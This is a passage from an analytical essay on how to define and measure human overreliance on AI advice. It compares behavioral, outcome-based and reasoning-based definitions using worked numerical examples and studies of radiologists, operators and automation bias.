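| The model rightly tells her that she needs no visa. She checks with the embassy, but a storm cancels her flight. | No | Yes | No |

At least two of the three definitions disagree about each trip. The table also leaves out half of the common definition, which is delegating when one should not. That half could apply to any of the four trips, because Ibrahim and colleagues don't specify when a person should not delegate.

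Three language models labeled 1,339 reports from the AI Incident Database, and all three labeled 147 of them as overreliance. A traveler who didn't check an AI's answer but got in anyway would be unlikely to appear in a database of incidents, so this count cannot show how often people rely on AI without checking. One of the researchers also labeled 100 reports by hand and agreed with the models on 78. Half of those 100 were supposed to be reports that the models had labeled as overreliance, but the published results imply that only 37 were.

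### The case for behavior

The common definition comes closest to defining overreliance by behavior, since adopting and delegating are things people do. This helps researchers, who can record whether a doctor changed her diagnosis but have to ask her how much she trusts the program that advised her. Behavior also determines what happens to other people, since a patient receives the treatment the doctor orders, whatever the doctor thinks of the program.

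Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, describe reliance as "the actual action conducted" rather than a feeling or an attitude. Ibrahim and colleagues quote this phrase but apply it to *over*reliance, which is a different claim. Their example is a programmer who accepts AI-written code that contains a security flaw. If a colleague accepts another suggestion after an equally brief look, and her code is secure, the two programmers have done the same thing, but only the first has adopted a wrong output, as the common definition requires. That definition is only partly about behavior, because "wrong" describes the advice and "should not" expresses a judgment about the decision.

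### Agreement, switching and weight of advice

Researchers commonly measure reliance on advice in three ways:

- **Agreement** is the share of a person's decisions that match the AI's advice. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, reanalyze an experiment by Liu and colleagues in which this figure was 85.9% for one group.
- **Switching** is how often people give up their first answer for the AI's. In an experiment by Schemmer and colleagues, people who saw advice without explanations gave up about 29% of the answers that the AI contradicted.
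- **Weight of advice**, the measure from the research on algorithm appreciation, is how far a person moves a numerical estimate toward the advice. Moving halfway gives 0.5.

Agreement is the easiest to measure but the least informative, because it includes people who would have given the same answer anyway, as in the used-car experiment. Two people who each answer 80% of yes-or-no questions correctly, and whose mistakes are independent, will agree on 68% of the questions without communicating. If one of them were an AI, a researcher who looked only at agreement might conclude that the person had relied on it for most of her answers.

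Switching avoids this problem if people answer once before they see the advice, as in the judge-advisor design. But as *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* warns, switching can't show whether people relied on the advice when their first answer already matched it. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) defines a person's level of reliance only over the cases where she and the AI differ. Weight of advice has the same limit, because its formula requires dividing by zero when a person's first estimate equals the advice.

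Reliance is harder to observe than Schemmer and colleagues suggest when they call it "directly observable". A researcher sees a person's final answer, but whether she relied on the advice also depends on what she would have answered without it. The answer she gives before seeing the advice is only a guide to that, because giving it can change how she treats the advice. A researcher can instead compare people who received advice with a randomly chosen group who did not. This shows how much the advice changed the group's answers, but not which people's answers changed because of it.

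A careful experiment can reduce these ordinary measurement problems. A harder problem remains even if the researcher knows exactly when each person relied on the AI.

### Two users with the same rate

Anna and Ben each answer 100 yes-or-no questions with help from an AI that is wrong about ten of them. Both follow 90 of its recommendations. Anna rejects the ten wrong ones, while Ben rejects ten right ones. Carla, who has the same AI, follows everything:

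| | Right advice followed | Wrong advice followed | Right advice rejected | Wrong advice rejected | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 100 |
| Ben | 80 | 10 | 10 | 0 | 80 |
| Carla | 90 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 90 |

Like the two doctors who each accepted 62 diagnoses, Anna and Ben have the same rate of reliance, 90%, but Anna makes no mistakes and Ben makes 20. Ben's result is less unusual than it looks, because someone who rejected ten recommendations at random would make 18 mistakes on average.

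The range of possible final accuracy is wider when the AI is worse. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of people who follow two thirds of the advice from an AI that is right two thirds of the time. Their final accuracy could be from 33.3% to 100%.

A rate of reliance can't be called too high without a standard to compare it with. *Explain To Decide* (2023), a review of research on AI explanations, cites an earlier warning against drawing conclusions from measures of reliance that lack a benchmark. Raees and Papangelis similarly point out that neither agreement nor switching shows whether reliance was appropriate. They found each measure in 8 of the 22 experiments they reviewed.

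Schoeffer and colleagues suggest that a person over-relies if she follows a larger share of the AI's recommendations than the AI gets right. By this standard, Anna and Ben both rely on the AI the right amount, and only Carla over-relies. Yet Carla gets ten more answers right than Ben. If she can't tell right advice from wrong, following all of it is the best she can do, and it seems odd to call that too much. Schoeffer and colleagues recognize that the rate at which people follow advice doesn't show how well they do, so they also score the quality of reliance from 0 to 1, by comparing a person's results with the best and worst possible at her rate. Anna scores 1 and Ben scores 0.

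Guo and colleagues use a more demanding standard. They compare a person with a hypothetical rational decision-maker who sees the same information and knows how reliable each source is. The person over-relies if she follows the AI in a larger share of disagreements than the rational decision-maker would.

Suppose a doctor and a program disagree about 40 scans, each of which either shows a fracture or doesn't. The program is right about 15 of the 20 blurry scans but only 5 of the 20 sharp ones. A rational doctor would follow it on the blurry scans and trust herself on the sharp ones, so she would follow it 50% of the time and get 30 scans right. A doctor who followed the program on all 40 would over-rely on it and get 20 right. One who followed it only on the *sharp* scans would get just 10 right, but she would also follow it 50% of the time, so by this definition she does not over-rely. Guo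 and colleagues attribute such mistakes to "discrimination loss", the loss from failing to tell when the AI is more likely to be right than the person.

This distinction is useful because she needs help recognizing good advice, not a general warning to follow less of it. But it is a little strange to say she doesn't rely on the program too much when she follows it on the scans where it is usually wrong. It seems more natural to say she over-relies on it for sharp scans and under-relies on it for blurry ones.

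### One behavior, opposite verdicts

The same behavior can count as both too much and too little reliance under different standards. Suppose an AI is right about 75 of 100 yes-or-no questions, and a person follows 15 of its wrong answers and rejects 12 of its right ones. Most of her 27 mistakes come from following wrong advice, which suggests overreliance. But she would have made only 25 mistakes by following all of the AI's advice, which suggests she relied on it too little. Guo and colleagues describe this contradiction in earlier research and blame the usual definition of appropriate reliance, which judges each decision by whether the advice was right.

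Something similar occurred when Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, before and after seeing an AI's answer. The AI was normally right 86% of the time, but the researchers chose 16 reviews so that it was right on half of them.

Among people who saw no explanations, those who were wrong at first switched to the AI's right answer 29.6% of the time, which Schemmer and colleagues consider serious underreliance. Those who were right at first kept their answer against wrong advice 71.9% of the time, which the researchers take as a sign that people could recognize wrong advice well. That is doubtful, because people gave in to wrong advice 28.1% of the time, almost as often as they accepted right advice. Someone who switched at random in 29% of disagreements would have produced nearly the same figures.

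It is also unclear whether these people relied on the AI too little. Their accuracy was 55.5% before they saw its advice and 53.9% afterward. The drop was not statistically significant, but it gives no reason to think that they should have switched more often in the same indiscriminate way. They would have benefited from switching more often when the AI was right, but they would have needed to know when that was. We could agree on every switch they made and still disagree about whether they relied on the AI too little.

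### Could checking count as behavior?

Someone could still define overreliance by behavior, as accepting advice without checking it. Checking is also something people do, by opening sources, repeating calculations or asking colleagues. Ibrahim and colleagues recommend recording which sources users click on, and suggest that people who rely heavily on a model but rarely verify its answers may be over-relying on it even when the usual measures look fine.

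Defining overreliance by what people do is an improvement, because it could identify the traveler who relied too much but was lucky. But a person who never checks a pocket calculator is not over-relying on it, whereas a lawyer who looks up only one of the six cases a language model cites may well be. How much checking is enough depends on how likely the machine is to be wrong and how serious a mistake would be, and a list of the sources someone opened shows neither.

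Behavior can therefore help settle whether someone relied on a system, but not whether they relied on it too much. This is especially clear with personal and moral advice, which *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* points out may have no single correct answer. Suppose a woman has decided not to move back to her hometown to care for her father. A language model recommends that she go, and she goes. Her change of mind is good evidence that she relied on the model. To argue that she relied on it too much, we would need to know more, such as how the move turned out or why she found the advice convincing.

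## Should overreliance be defined by results?

Judging reliance by results can mean three things. A person might count as having relied too much if the advice was wrong, if her final decision was wrong, or if relying had a worse expected result than not relying, given what she could know beforehand.

Suppose a doctor asks a program which bacterium is causing a patient's infection. Even if the program names the wrong one, her decision can be right, because the antibiotic she prescribes may also kill the actual cause. Her decision can also be wrong after correct advice, for example if she misjudges the dose. Suppose further that the program is right about such infections only one time in five, while a quick lab test is nearly always right. If she skips the test and follows the program, she has made a poor choice, even if the program happens to be right this time.

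On a yes-or-no question, anyone who follows wrong advice also makes a wrong decision, so many experiments cannot show whether overreliance should mean following wrong advice or making a wrong decision. Even in these experiments, whether relying on the advice was a bad bet is a separate question, because a bet is good or bad before anyone knows the result.

### Defining misuse one way and measuring it another

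Dzindolet and colleagues define misuse as relying on an automated aid that a rational decision maker would ignore. Such a person relies on an aid when this will maximize gains or minimize losses, and otherwise ignores it. "Will maximize" could refer to actual results, but even a rational person can act only on what she expects, so misuse depends on expected results.

The soldier-spotting experiment used a different standard. It measured misuse by the students' error rate when the detector was wrong, so their reliance was judged by whether the advice was wrong. The students made more errors when the detector was wrong than when it was right, but a student who used it sensibly could easily produce the same pattern.

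A hypothetical student sees half of the slides clearly and judges those perfectly, but can only guess on the rest. The detector is right about 75% of the slides of each kind. She makes the fewest errors by trusting her own judgment on the clear slides and the detector on the others. She is then wrong on half of the slides where the detector is wrong and on none where it is right. Those error rates of .50 and 0 look like a great deal of misuse and no disuse, even though she is using the best strategy available to her.

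The experiment does contain better evidence of a fault. The students knew how reliable their detectors were, and a sensible student would rely much more on one that was right 90% of the time than on one that was right 60%. Dzindolet and colleagues did not find that students relied more on the more reliable detectors. If the students really relied on all the detectors equally, at least one group relied on its detector too much or too little, but we can't tell which.

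### When better results mean more "overreliance"

Suppose that an AI answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, while a person working alone answers 70 correctly. She can't tell which of the AI's answers are wrong. If she follows it every time, she gets 90 right and adopts ten wrong answers, each of which counts as overreliance if we go by whether the advice was wrong. If she instead follows it on 90 questions chosen at random and answers the other ten herself, she adopts only nine of its wrong answers, on average. But she gets about 88 right, 81 from the AI and 7 from herself. Following it less often continues the pattern:

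| Questions on which she takes the AI's answer | Wrong answers she takes from the AI | Her right answers in total |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 90 | 9 | 88 |
| 50 | 5 | 80 |
| 0 | 0 | 70 |

For every wrong answer she avoids taking from the AI, she loses two right answers on average. She can eliminate this kind of overreliance only by ignoring the AI completely, which gives the worst result in the table.

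If these are yes-or-no questions and she and the AI err independently, they will disagree on 34 of them, and the AI will be right on 27 of those. Keeping her own answer whenever they disagree would therefore make her wrong more often than accepting the AI's.

A narrower definition has the same problem. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* counts overreliance only when a person's first answer was right and she gave it up for wrong advice. She could do this on seven of the 100 questions, and if she always follows the AI, she does it on all seven. Her relative self-reliance is therefore 0, the worst possible score, even though she is using the best strategy available to her.

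A defender of these definitions could reply that they describe an ideal. Raees and Papangelis cite a definition of appropriate reliance as the ability to tell right advice from wrong and act accordingly. The person in the example lacks that ability, and with it she would get 97 answers right. But she can't make up for the lack by relying on the AI less. Calling her ten mistakes overreliance suggests that she could, and someone who took the label seriously might train her to rely on the AI less and so get more answers wrong.

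### Grading the strategy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) distinguishes outcome-graded from strategy-graded reliance. Outcome-graded reliance is appropriate if a person accepts the AI's advice when it is right and rejects it when it is wrong. Strategy-graded reliance is appropriate if she accepts the advice when she should expect the AI to outperform her, and rejects it otherwise.

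Fok and Weld prefer to judge the strategy, partly because nobody can apply the outcome standard until the result is known. That standard can also lead to opposite judgments of identical decisions. Suppose two people apply for a loan with exactly the same details, and an AI advises a bank officer that neither is likely to default. She lends to both, and one defaults. By the outcome standard, she relied on the AI appropriately for one applicant and too much for the other, although she had no way to tell them apart. Fok and Weld also imagine a person who is right 60% of the time and an AI that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person is unsure and follows the AI, it seems strange to call this inappropriate because the AI turned out to be wrong.

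Another of their examples is less convincing. Avery and Blake sort images into 1,000 categories. Alone, Avery is right about 80% of the images and Blake about 50%. Their AI is right about only 10%, but it explains its answers so well that both can always tell when it is right. They accept those answers and work out the rest themselves:

Avery: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.82

Blake: 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.50 = 0.55

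Avery and Blake both have nearly perfect outcome-graded reliance, yet Avery's team scores 82% and Blake's 55%. Fok and Weld present this as a limitation of the outcome standard, and it does show that good reliance doesn't guarantee a good score. But Avery and Blake also follow the AI exactly when they should expect it to do better than they would, so their strategy-graded reliance is just as good. Blake's team scores lower because he is worse at recognizing images, which a definition of overreliance doesn't need to capture.

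To grade the strategy, we also have to decide what information to count. Fok and Weld mention several possibilities, including the AI's overall record, the details of the case, and the recommendation itself. A camera's automatic exposure, for example, usually works well but can fail in snow. A beginner who leaves it on in a snowy field has chosen well if we count only its overall record, but badly if we count what experienced photographers know about snow. Fok and Weld don't choose between these possibilities, so two people could agree to grade her strategy and still disagree about whether she over-relied.

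### What a mistake would cost

*AI Risk Atlas* (2025), a catalog of risks from AI, describes over-reliance as accepting a model's output when it is "likely incorrect". Someone could apply this standard before knowing the result, but it leaves out the alternatives and the stakes. If an AI is right 60% of the time, its output is likely correct, but a doctor who would be right 90% of the time still shouldn't follow it.

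*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) gives a biopsy example in which the stakes matter. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if she doesn't, and not doing one scores a fixed amount in between. If that amount is 0.2, a biopsy is worthwhile whenever the chance of disease is above 20%. A program that flags patients with a 30% chance of disease will be wrong about seven in ten of them. Its output is "likely incorrect" each time, but the doctor should still follow it and do the biopsy.

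Guo and colleagues build such payoffs into their 2024 framework, which defines overreliance as following the AI more often than a rational decision maker would. They also measure how much a person loses by it. They start with the best score that anyone could expect by choosing well between the person's answers and the AI's. They compare this with the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall. The difference, which I will call the gap, is the most that combining them could add. They then divide a person's shortfall into two parts:

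Reliance loss = (best possible score − best score at her rate of reliance) / gap

Discrimination loss = (best score at her rate of reliance − her actual score) / gap

In the earlier example, a doctor and a program disagree about 40 scans. The program is right about 15 of the 20 blurry scans and 5 of the 20 sharp ones. Always following either of them gives 20 right answers, and following the program only on the blurry scans gives 30, so the gap is 10. If the doctor follows the program on 17 blurry scans and 13 sharp ones, she gets 22 right on average. Anyone who follows it on 30 scans can expect at most 25, by including all the blurry ones. Her reliance loss is therefore (30 − 25) / 10 = 0.5, and her discrimination loss is (25 − 22) / 10 = 0.3. She lost five right answers by following the program too often and another three by following it on the wrong scans.

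Separating the losses can change what an experiment seems to show. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from a law school admission test with an AI's help. Explanations of the AI's advice didn't improve their results, and the researchers suspected that overreliance was the reason. Guo and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that people followed the AI more often than a rational decision maker would, but that this lowered their performance very little. Most of their loss came from following it on the wrong questions.

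It is hard to calculate what a rational decision maker would do without using the outcomes. If every question in an experiment is different, a benchmark fitted to the experiment's own data can in effect contain the answer to each one, so people are compared with someone who has hindsight. Guo and colleagues call this problem overfitting. For their main results they use the overfitted benchmark as an upper limit, and they report that their conclusions also hold with a cruder benchmark that groups similar questions.

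### Radiologists who gave the AI too little weight

Experts can under-rely on AI by this kind of standard even when they clearly respond to its advice. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026), 227 professional radiologists estimated the chance that chest X-rays showed various abnormalities, with and without seeing an AI's estimates. The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its estimates moved theirs 18.3% closer to the AI's, but did not make them more accurate on average.

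The researchers compared the radiologists with someone who updates her beliefs by Bayes' theorem. She starts with the odds from her own reading of the case and multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence. This strength is how many times likelier the AI's estimate would be if the abnormality were present than if it were absent. In logarithms, the model is:

log(final odds) = b × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + d × log(own odds)

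For a perfect Bayesian, b and d are both 1. The researchers estimated that the radiologists had a b of 0.26 and a d of 0.88, a pattern they call "automation neglect".

Suppose a radiologist thinks there is a 20% chance of an abnormality, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI's evidence is independent of her own and strong enough to multiply those odds by 16. A Bayesian would move to odds of 4 to 1, or 80%. A radiologist with the estimated weights would move only to about 38%. Moving that little is underreliance, whether or not this patient turns out to have the abnormality.

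A second mistake complicates this verdict. The radiologists treated the AI's estimate as independent of their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray, so in effect they counted some of the evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues show that if people's only mistake were giving the AI too little weight, its help could never make their decisions worse. Yet the radiologists did worse with its help when the AI was uncertain. When it put the chance of an abnormality between 20% and 60%, they raised their estimates on average, whereas a Bayesian would have lowered them. The term "underreliance" doesn't explain why they sometimes moved in the wrong direction, because it describes only how little weight they gave the AI.

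It is also debatable whether the radiologists could have known better. Before starting, they saw a summary of the AI's performance and 50 example cases, which may not be enough to work out how much its estimates overlap with their own. Agarwal and colleagues take no position on whether the radiologists reasoned badly or had a mistaken picture of the AI and reasoned well from it. The result shows that they gave the AI less weight than it deserved, but they may not have had reason to give it more.

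The researchers measured accuracy against the averaged opinion of five experienced chest specialists, because no definitive test exists for most of these abnormalities. Their main findings held when they built this standard in other ways. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), another experiment on how people respond to AI recommendations, also finds automation neglect. Its participants gave weight to their own first assessments even though the AI was often more accurate.

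### The case for judging by results

Defining overreliance by results is popular for good reasons. A researcher who knows the right answers can count how often people accepted wrong advice, without working out what a rational person would have done. The count also tracks harm, since the wrong treatment is just as bad for a patient when her doctor had good reason to choose it. One result may be luck, but luck should even out over many cases.

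It does even out in total scores. If the AI is right 90% of the time, the person is right 70% of the time, and their errors are independent, a person who follows the AI on a random 90 of 100 questions and answers the rest alone will do at least as well as one who follows it on all 100 about one time in five. Over 1,000 questions, following it on a random 90% would almost never do as well, so comparing the totals for long enough would identify the better strategy.

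The count of wrong advice accepted doesn't even out in the same way. Someone who always follows this AI will accept about 1,000 wrong answers in 10,000 questions, and the share will stay at about 10% however many more she answers. Her "overreliance" is simply the AI's error rate. Results over many cases are good evidence about a strategy only if we count its gains as well as its losses.

Results are also much harder to judge outside an experiment. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. This could mean less disuse or more misuse, depending on how often the AI was right about the disputed scans.

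Later scans can settle some of these disputes. When radiologists had diagnosed a clot against the AI's advice, the radiologist and the AI agreed that there was no clot in 54% of subsequent scans within 30 days. The radiologist may have been wrong the first time, or the clot may have cleared by then. Patients who have follow-up tests are also not a random sample, because, as Agarwal and colleagues point out, whether a patient has one often depends on what the radiologist recommended.

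The argument from harm is the strongest of the three, but it supports counting harm rather than calling every harmful case overreliance. A hospital deciding whether to keep a program needs to know how many patients receive the wrong treatment because of it. The hospital can count those patients without assuming that their doctors relied on the program too much.

### Relying and missing one's goal

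Under one of the definitions applied earlier to the traveler who asked about a visa, a person over-relies on a language model if she relies on it and doesn't get the outcome she wanted. Unlike a definition that counts wrong advice, this one can cover advice that has no single right answer. But it makes overreliance depend on luck in individual cases.

A farmer has seedlings worth $200, and covering them for the night would cost $20 in labor. A language model connected to a reliable forecasting service tells her that the chance of frost is 5%. The expected cost of not covering them is therefore $10, so she leaves them uncovered, and a frost kills them. If overreliance is defined by results, she over-relied on the model, because she relied on it and missed her goal.

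Her neighbor has the same seedlings and the same labor costs. At a time of year when three nights in ten bring frost, he asks a language model with no access to weather data whether there will be frost, and gets the answer no. That answer doesn't change the odds, so leaving his seedlings uncovered has an expected cost of $60. He leaves them uncovered anyway, and the night stays mild. He got the result he wanted, so he did not over-rely.

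Both verdicts seem backward. The definition could require that relying on the model caused the loss, so that the traveler whose flight was canceled by a storm would no longer count as overrelying. But the first farmer still would, because she lost her seedlings by following the forecast, and her neighbor still would not, having lost nothing.

Overreliance can also be defined by what a given level of reliance usually leads to, which keeps the link to a person's goals without depending on luck. *Offloading Score* does this for a different goal, that users still understand the system afterward. It sets a limit at the level of reliance where users' scores on questions about the system tend to fall below 0.33. Researchers can then use this limit from past cases to predict poor understanding in new users before testing them.

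Reliance still predicts understanding only weakly, with a correlation of −0.145 across all users. The correlation strengthened to −0.440 when the researchers left out 30% of users, a group who had relied heavily on the AI and still understood the system well. A limit on reliance based on the other users would label many of this group as over-reliant, even though they had gained the understanding it was meant to protect.

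## Should overreliance be defined by the reasoning behind a choice?

The farmer's neighbor had no good reason to believe the language model's answer, and he kept his seedlings only because the night happened to stay mild. Anyone who thinks he relied on the model too much is judging how he reached his choice. On this view, people over-rely on a machine when they defer to it without adequate grounds or checks, even if its advice proves right.

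Mosier and Skitka's 1996 definition of automation bias takes the same approach. It defines the bias as using a machine's cue as a shortcut, whether or not the cue is right. A pilot who accepts a computer's flight plan without considering any other shows the bias even if the plan is the best available. Dzindolet and colleagues add that the bias comes in degrees. A person may adopt the machine's answer at once, or may still decide for herself but give its answer too much weight. They also think the shortcut is often appropriate, so they count automation bias as misuse only in some conditions.

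Judging a person's reasoning is slightly different from judging her strategy. A strategy can be good, given what she could have known, even if she chose it for a bad reason. Suppose a doctor follows a diagnostic program because she likes its confident tone. A published trial, which she hasn't read, found that the program does better than doctors like her. Her strategy is good, but her reason for it is bad, and she would have followed a much worse program that had the same tone.

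### How often an ideal monitor looks

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Operators with several things to watch can look at each of them only some of the time, so even those who divide their attention perfectly will miss some faults. To show that operators were complacent, a researcher has to work out how often an ideal monitor would check and then show that they checked less often. By this standard, the low detection rates in the 1993 monitoring experiment do not by themselves show complacency.

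Suppose a machine develops a fault about once in 100 hours. The fault ruins a batch worth $7,200 unless the operator notices it in time, and the time he has is anywhere from 0 to 60 minutes, with every length equally likely. Each look at the machine costs him $1 of working time. If he looks every ten minutes, a fault waits five minutes on average before he sees it, so the chance that it ruins the batch first is 5/60, or 1 in 12. For an interval of T minutes, up to an hour, the expected cost is:

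Cost per hour = $1 × 60/T + (1/100) × $7,200 × T/120

| He looks every | Cost of looking, per hour | Expected loss from ruined batches, per hour | Total | Faults he catches too late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $12 | $3 | $15 | 1 in 24 |
| 10 minutes | $6 | $6 | $12 | 1 in 12 |
| 20 minutes | $3 | $12 | $15 | 1 in 6 |

A single ruined batch is weak evidence that an operator was complacent, and a single rescued batch is even weaker evidence that he was careful. An operator who checks the machine every ten minutes, which is the best interval, still loses one faulty batch in 12. One who checks every 20 minutes is complacent, but he loses only one in six. If half of all operators check every ten minutes and half every 20, a third of the ruined batches will belong to operators who checked at the best interval.

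The best interval depends on how often the machine fails and how much the batch is worth. If faults were a quarter as common, the interval would double to 20 minutes, so people who watch a reliable machine less may be right to do so. If the batch were worth four times as much, the interval would halve to five minutes.

*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applies a cost function to a flight simulation in which one of several tasks is automated. Unlike in the batch example, the best strategy in this model is the same however reliable the automation is. This may be because of how long faults last. If every fault stays visible for exactly ten seconds, each extra look adds the same chance of catching one until the looks are ten seconds apart. The best strategy is then to look every ten seconds or not at all, and a small change in reliability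 doesn't change which is better.

When the researchers applied their model to data from earlier experiments, people whose automation had constant, high reliability monitored it in a more costly way. This is some evidence of real complacency, if the model has the costs right.

### Experiments that measured checking

A group at the Berlin Institute of Technology found a way to record directly how people check an automated aid's diagnoses. Participants oversee a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, which runs itself until something breaks. The aid then raises an alarm and offers a diagnosis. In the 2012 version, most of the readings that would confirm or refute the diagnosis stay hidden until the participant clicks on them, and each then appears for ten seconds. The researchers worked out in advance which readings a participant needs to check for each fault, so they can compare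 those with the ones she opened.

Elin Bahner, Anke Hüper and Dietrich Manzey introduced this measure in 2008. In their experiment, 21% of participants followed the aid when it gave a wrong diagnosis. In a second experiment from the same year, with 24 participants, the figure was 75%. In both, most of the people who followed the wrong diagnosis had not checked everything they needed to, so commission errors seemed to result from inadequate checking.

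The second experiment also showed that people can learn to check one part of a machine and not another. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey let some participants experience missed alarms during training and merely told the others that failures might occur. Those who had experienced them later monitored the alarms better and made fewer omission errors. But they didn't check the aid's diagnoses any more carefully, and they followed wrong ones just as readily.

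Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, found that checking did not protect people as well as the earlier results had suggested. They trained 56 engineering students to diagnose faults by hand. During the experiment, 14 continued to work by hand, while the other 42 had one of three aids for part of the time. Every aid gave a diagnosis. One also listed the steps for dealing with the fault, and another carried them out once the student approved. The students also did two smaller tasks at the same time, and the experimenters had warned them to check each diagnosis because the aid was not perfect.

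After 18 correct diagnoses, the aid gave a wrong one, and 18 of the 42 students followed it. The fault was not especially hard to identify, since 13 of the 14 students who worked by hand did so. Only seven of the 18 who followed the aid had skipped a necessary check, while the other 11 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong.

Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading when the readings didn't fit the diagnosis, while those who missed it spent about as long as they had when the aid was right. Manzey and colleagues suspected that the students who missed it were "looking-but-not-seeing", meaning they carried out the check but no longer paid attention to what it showed.

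To test this, they ran a second experiment with 88 students and stopped the simulation as soon as each student had accepted or rejected a wrong diagnosis. They then asked what the student had looked at and what it had shown. Eleven students had accepted the diagnosis. Six of them had not opened all the necessary readings. The other five had opened them, but four could not correctly report what they had seen. The remaining student remembered all the evidence against the diagnosis but could not clearly explain why he had accepted it. Among the 77 who had rejected the diagnosis, only four failed to recall everything they needed.

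These numbers are very small, and there are possible explanations besides inattention. Three of the four students reported that the nitrogen flow had been normal, as it would have been if the aid had been right, but it was actually much lower. They may have paid attention but misread the value as the one they expected, or they may have read it correctly and then misremembered it after accepting the diagnosis. Manzey and colleagues considered such a misreading unlikely in the earlier experiment, because the students were well trained and the readings plainly contradicted the aid.

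Whichever explanation is right, opening the readings didn't help these students. A check seems adequate only if a bad result could have changed the person's decision. Someone who would have accepted the diagnosis whatever the readings showed has not really checked it, even if the log shows that she opened every reading.

Seeing the aid fail did change how people checked. Half of the 88 students saw it give one wrong diagnosis at the start of the session. Only 2 of these 44 followed the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the other 44. In the longer sessions, students who had not seen the early failure opened 92.0% of the necessary readings, while those who had opened 97.4%. The students who had seen it slowly regained trust in the aid as it gave more correct diagnoses, but they kept checking just as thoroughly. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* claims that training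 cannot prevent automation bias. That may be true if "prevent" means "eliminate", but an early failure seems to reduce the bias considerably.

The students who skipped readings may not all have been complacent. Manzey and colleagues compared them with someone who opens everything needed to be certain of a diagnosis, whereas Moray and Inagaki's ideal monitor also has to consider the time and effort that checking takes. In the first experiment, students completed 97.6% of the necessary checks when a fault required only two readings, and 91.1% when it also required them to intervene in the system. A complacent person would skip the most troublesome checks, but so would a sensible person who had other tasks to do and an aid that had never been wrong. Almost all of the students who had never seen the aid fail skipped something, so counting every skipped check as overreliance would include nearly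 all of them, even though most still caught the error.

### Three ways to choose wrongly

A person can rely on a machine too much without reasoning about it at all. Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002), in *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, identify three errors behind inappropriate decisions to use or not use automation:

- In a *recognition error*, the operator doesn't realize that both an automated and a manual option are available.
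- In an *appraisal error*, she knows about both options but misjudges how useful one or both of them would be.
- In an *action error*, she knowingly chooses the option with the lowest expected outcome.

A hotel manager needs to translate a list of allergens for a guest. One of her cooks speaks the guest's language and would translate it more accurately than a translation program. If she uses the program because it never occurs to her to ask him, she makes a recognition error. If she considers asking him but wrongly believes the program is more accurate, she makes an appraisal error. If she knows the cook would do better but uses the program because she dislikes asking him for favors, she makes an action error.

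The guest gets the same list in each case, so the manager's behavior and the result don't show which error she made. But the errors need different remedies. Figures on the program's accuracy might correct her appraisal error, but they wouldn't help with the other two. A reminder that a cook speaks the language would help only if she hadn't thought of him.

The action error is the most puzzling, because people rarely choose what they think is worse. Using the program spares the manager an awkward conversation, so her choice is the worst one only if we judge it by the guest's safety. Before calling something an action error, we need to decide whose goals count, and which ones. The category is still useful because it covers people like the tired pharmacist, who relied on her program despite knowing its faults.

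The three errors alone don't amount to a definition based on reasoning. Beck and colleagues describe misuse as the over-utilization of automation, and an appraisal error can lead to it even when the person reasoned well. Suppose the manager had read an independent test that rated the program above most bilingual speakers, and couldn't have known that the testers had made a mistake. She would still use the program when the cook was the better choice, but she would have good grounds, so according to the reasoning view she would not be over-relying.

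If the program were actually better than the cook, a manager who used it without thinking to ask him would have chosen the better option by accident. Beck and colleagues would not count this as misuse, but someone who judges her reasoning might still say that she relied on the program too much.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Checking takes time, and a person who verified every answer from a machine might as well do the work herself. Suppose a language model makes a mistake in 2 of every 100 unit conversions. A cook asks it to convert a cake recipe from ounces to grams. A mistake would waste $10 of ingredients, so an unchecked answer has an expected cost of 20 cents, and spending several minutes on a check is probably not worth it. A nurse asks the same model to convert a dose for a child, where a mistake could be fatal. If neither of them checks, only the nurse relies on the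 model too much, even though both use it for the same kind of answer.

How much checking is enough depends on how much harm a mistake would do, so someone who defines overreliance by reasoning still has to estimate expected results. They must also ask whether the person's reasons and checks met that standard. A nurse who skips checking an answer because she thinks the model is never wrong fails the standard, even if the answer is correct.

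People also have limited time and attention. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* suggests that users may accept a model's output without proper verification when a task demands more than they can process. This may well explain much unchecked reliance, but it doesn't make the reliance adequate. If the nurse has 40 patients and no time to check the dose, the child is in just as much danger. Her workload may make it unreasonable to expect more of her, but it doesn't affect whether the dose needed a check.

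### Deferring to a proven source

Nobody can check everything they believe. In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reasons to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reasons to think an expert has it. He concluded that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. A patient who overrules her specialist after reading a little about her illness may be thinking for herself and still be less rational than one who takes the specialist's advice.

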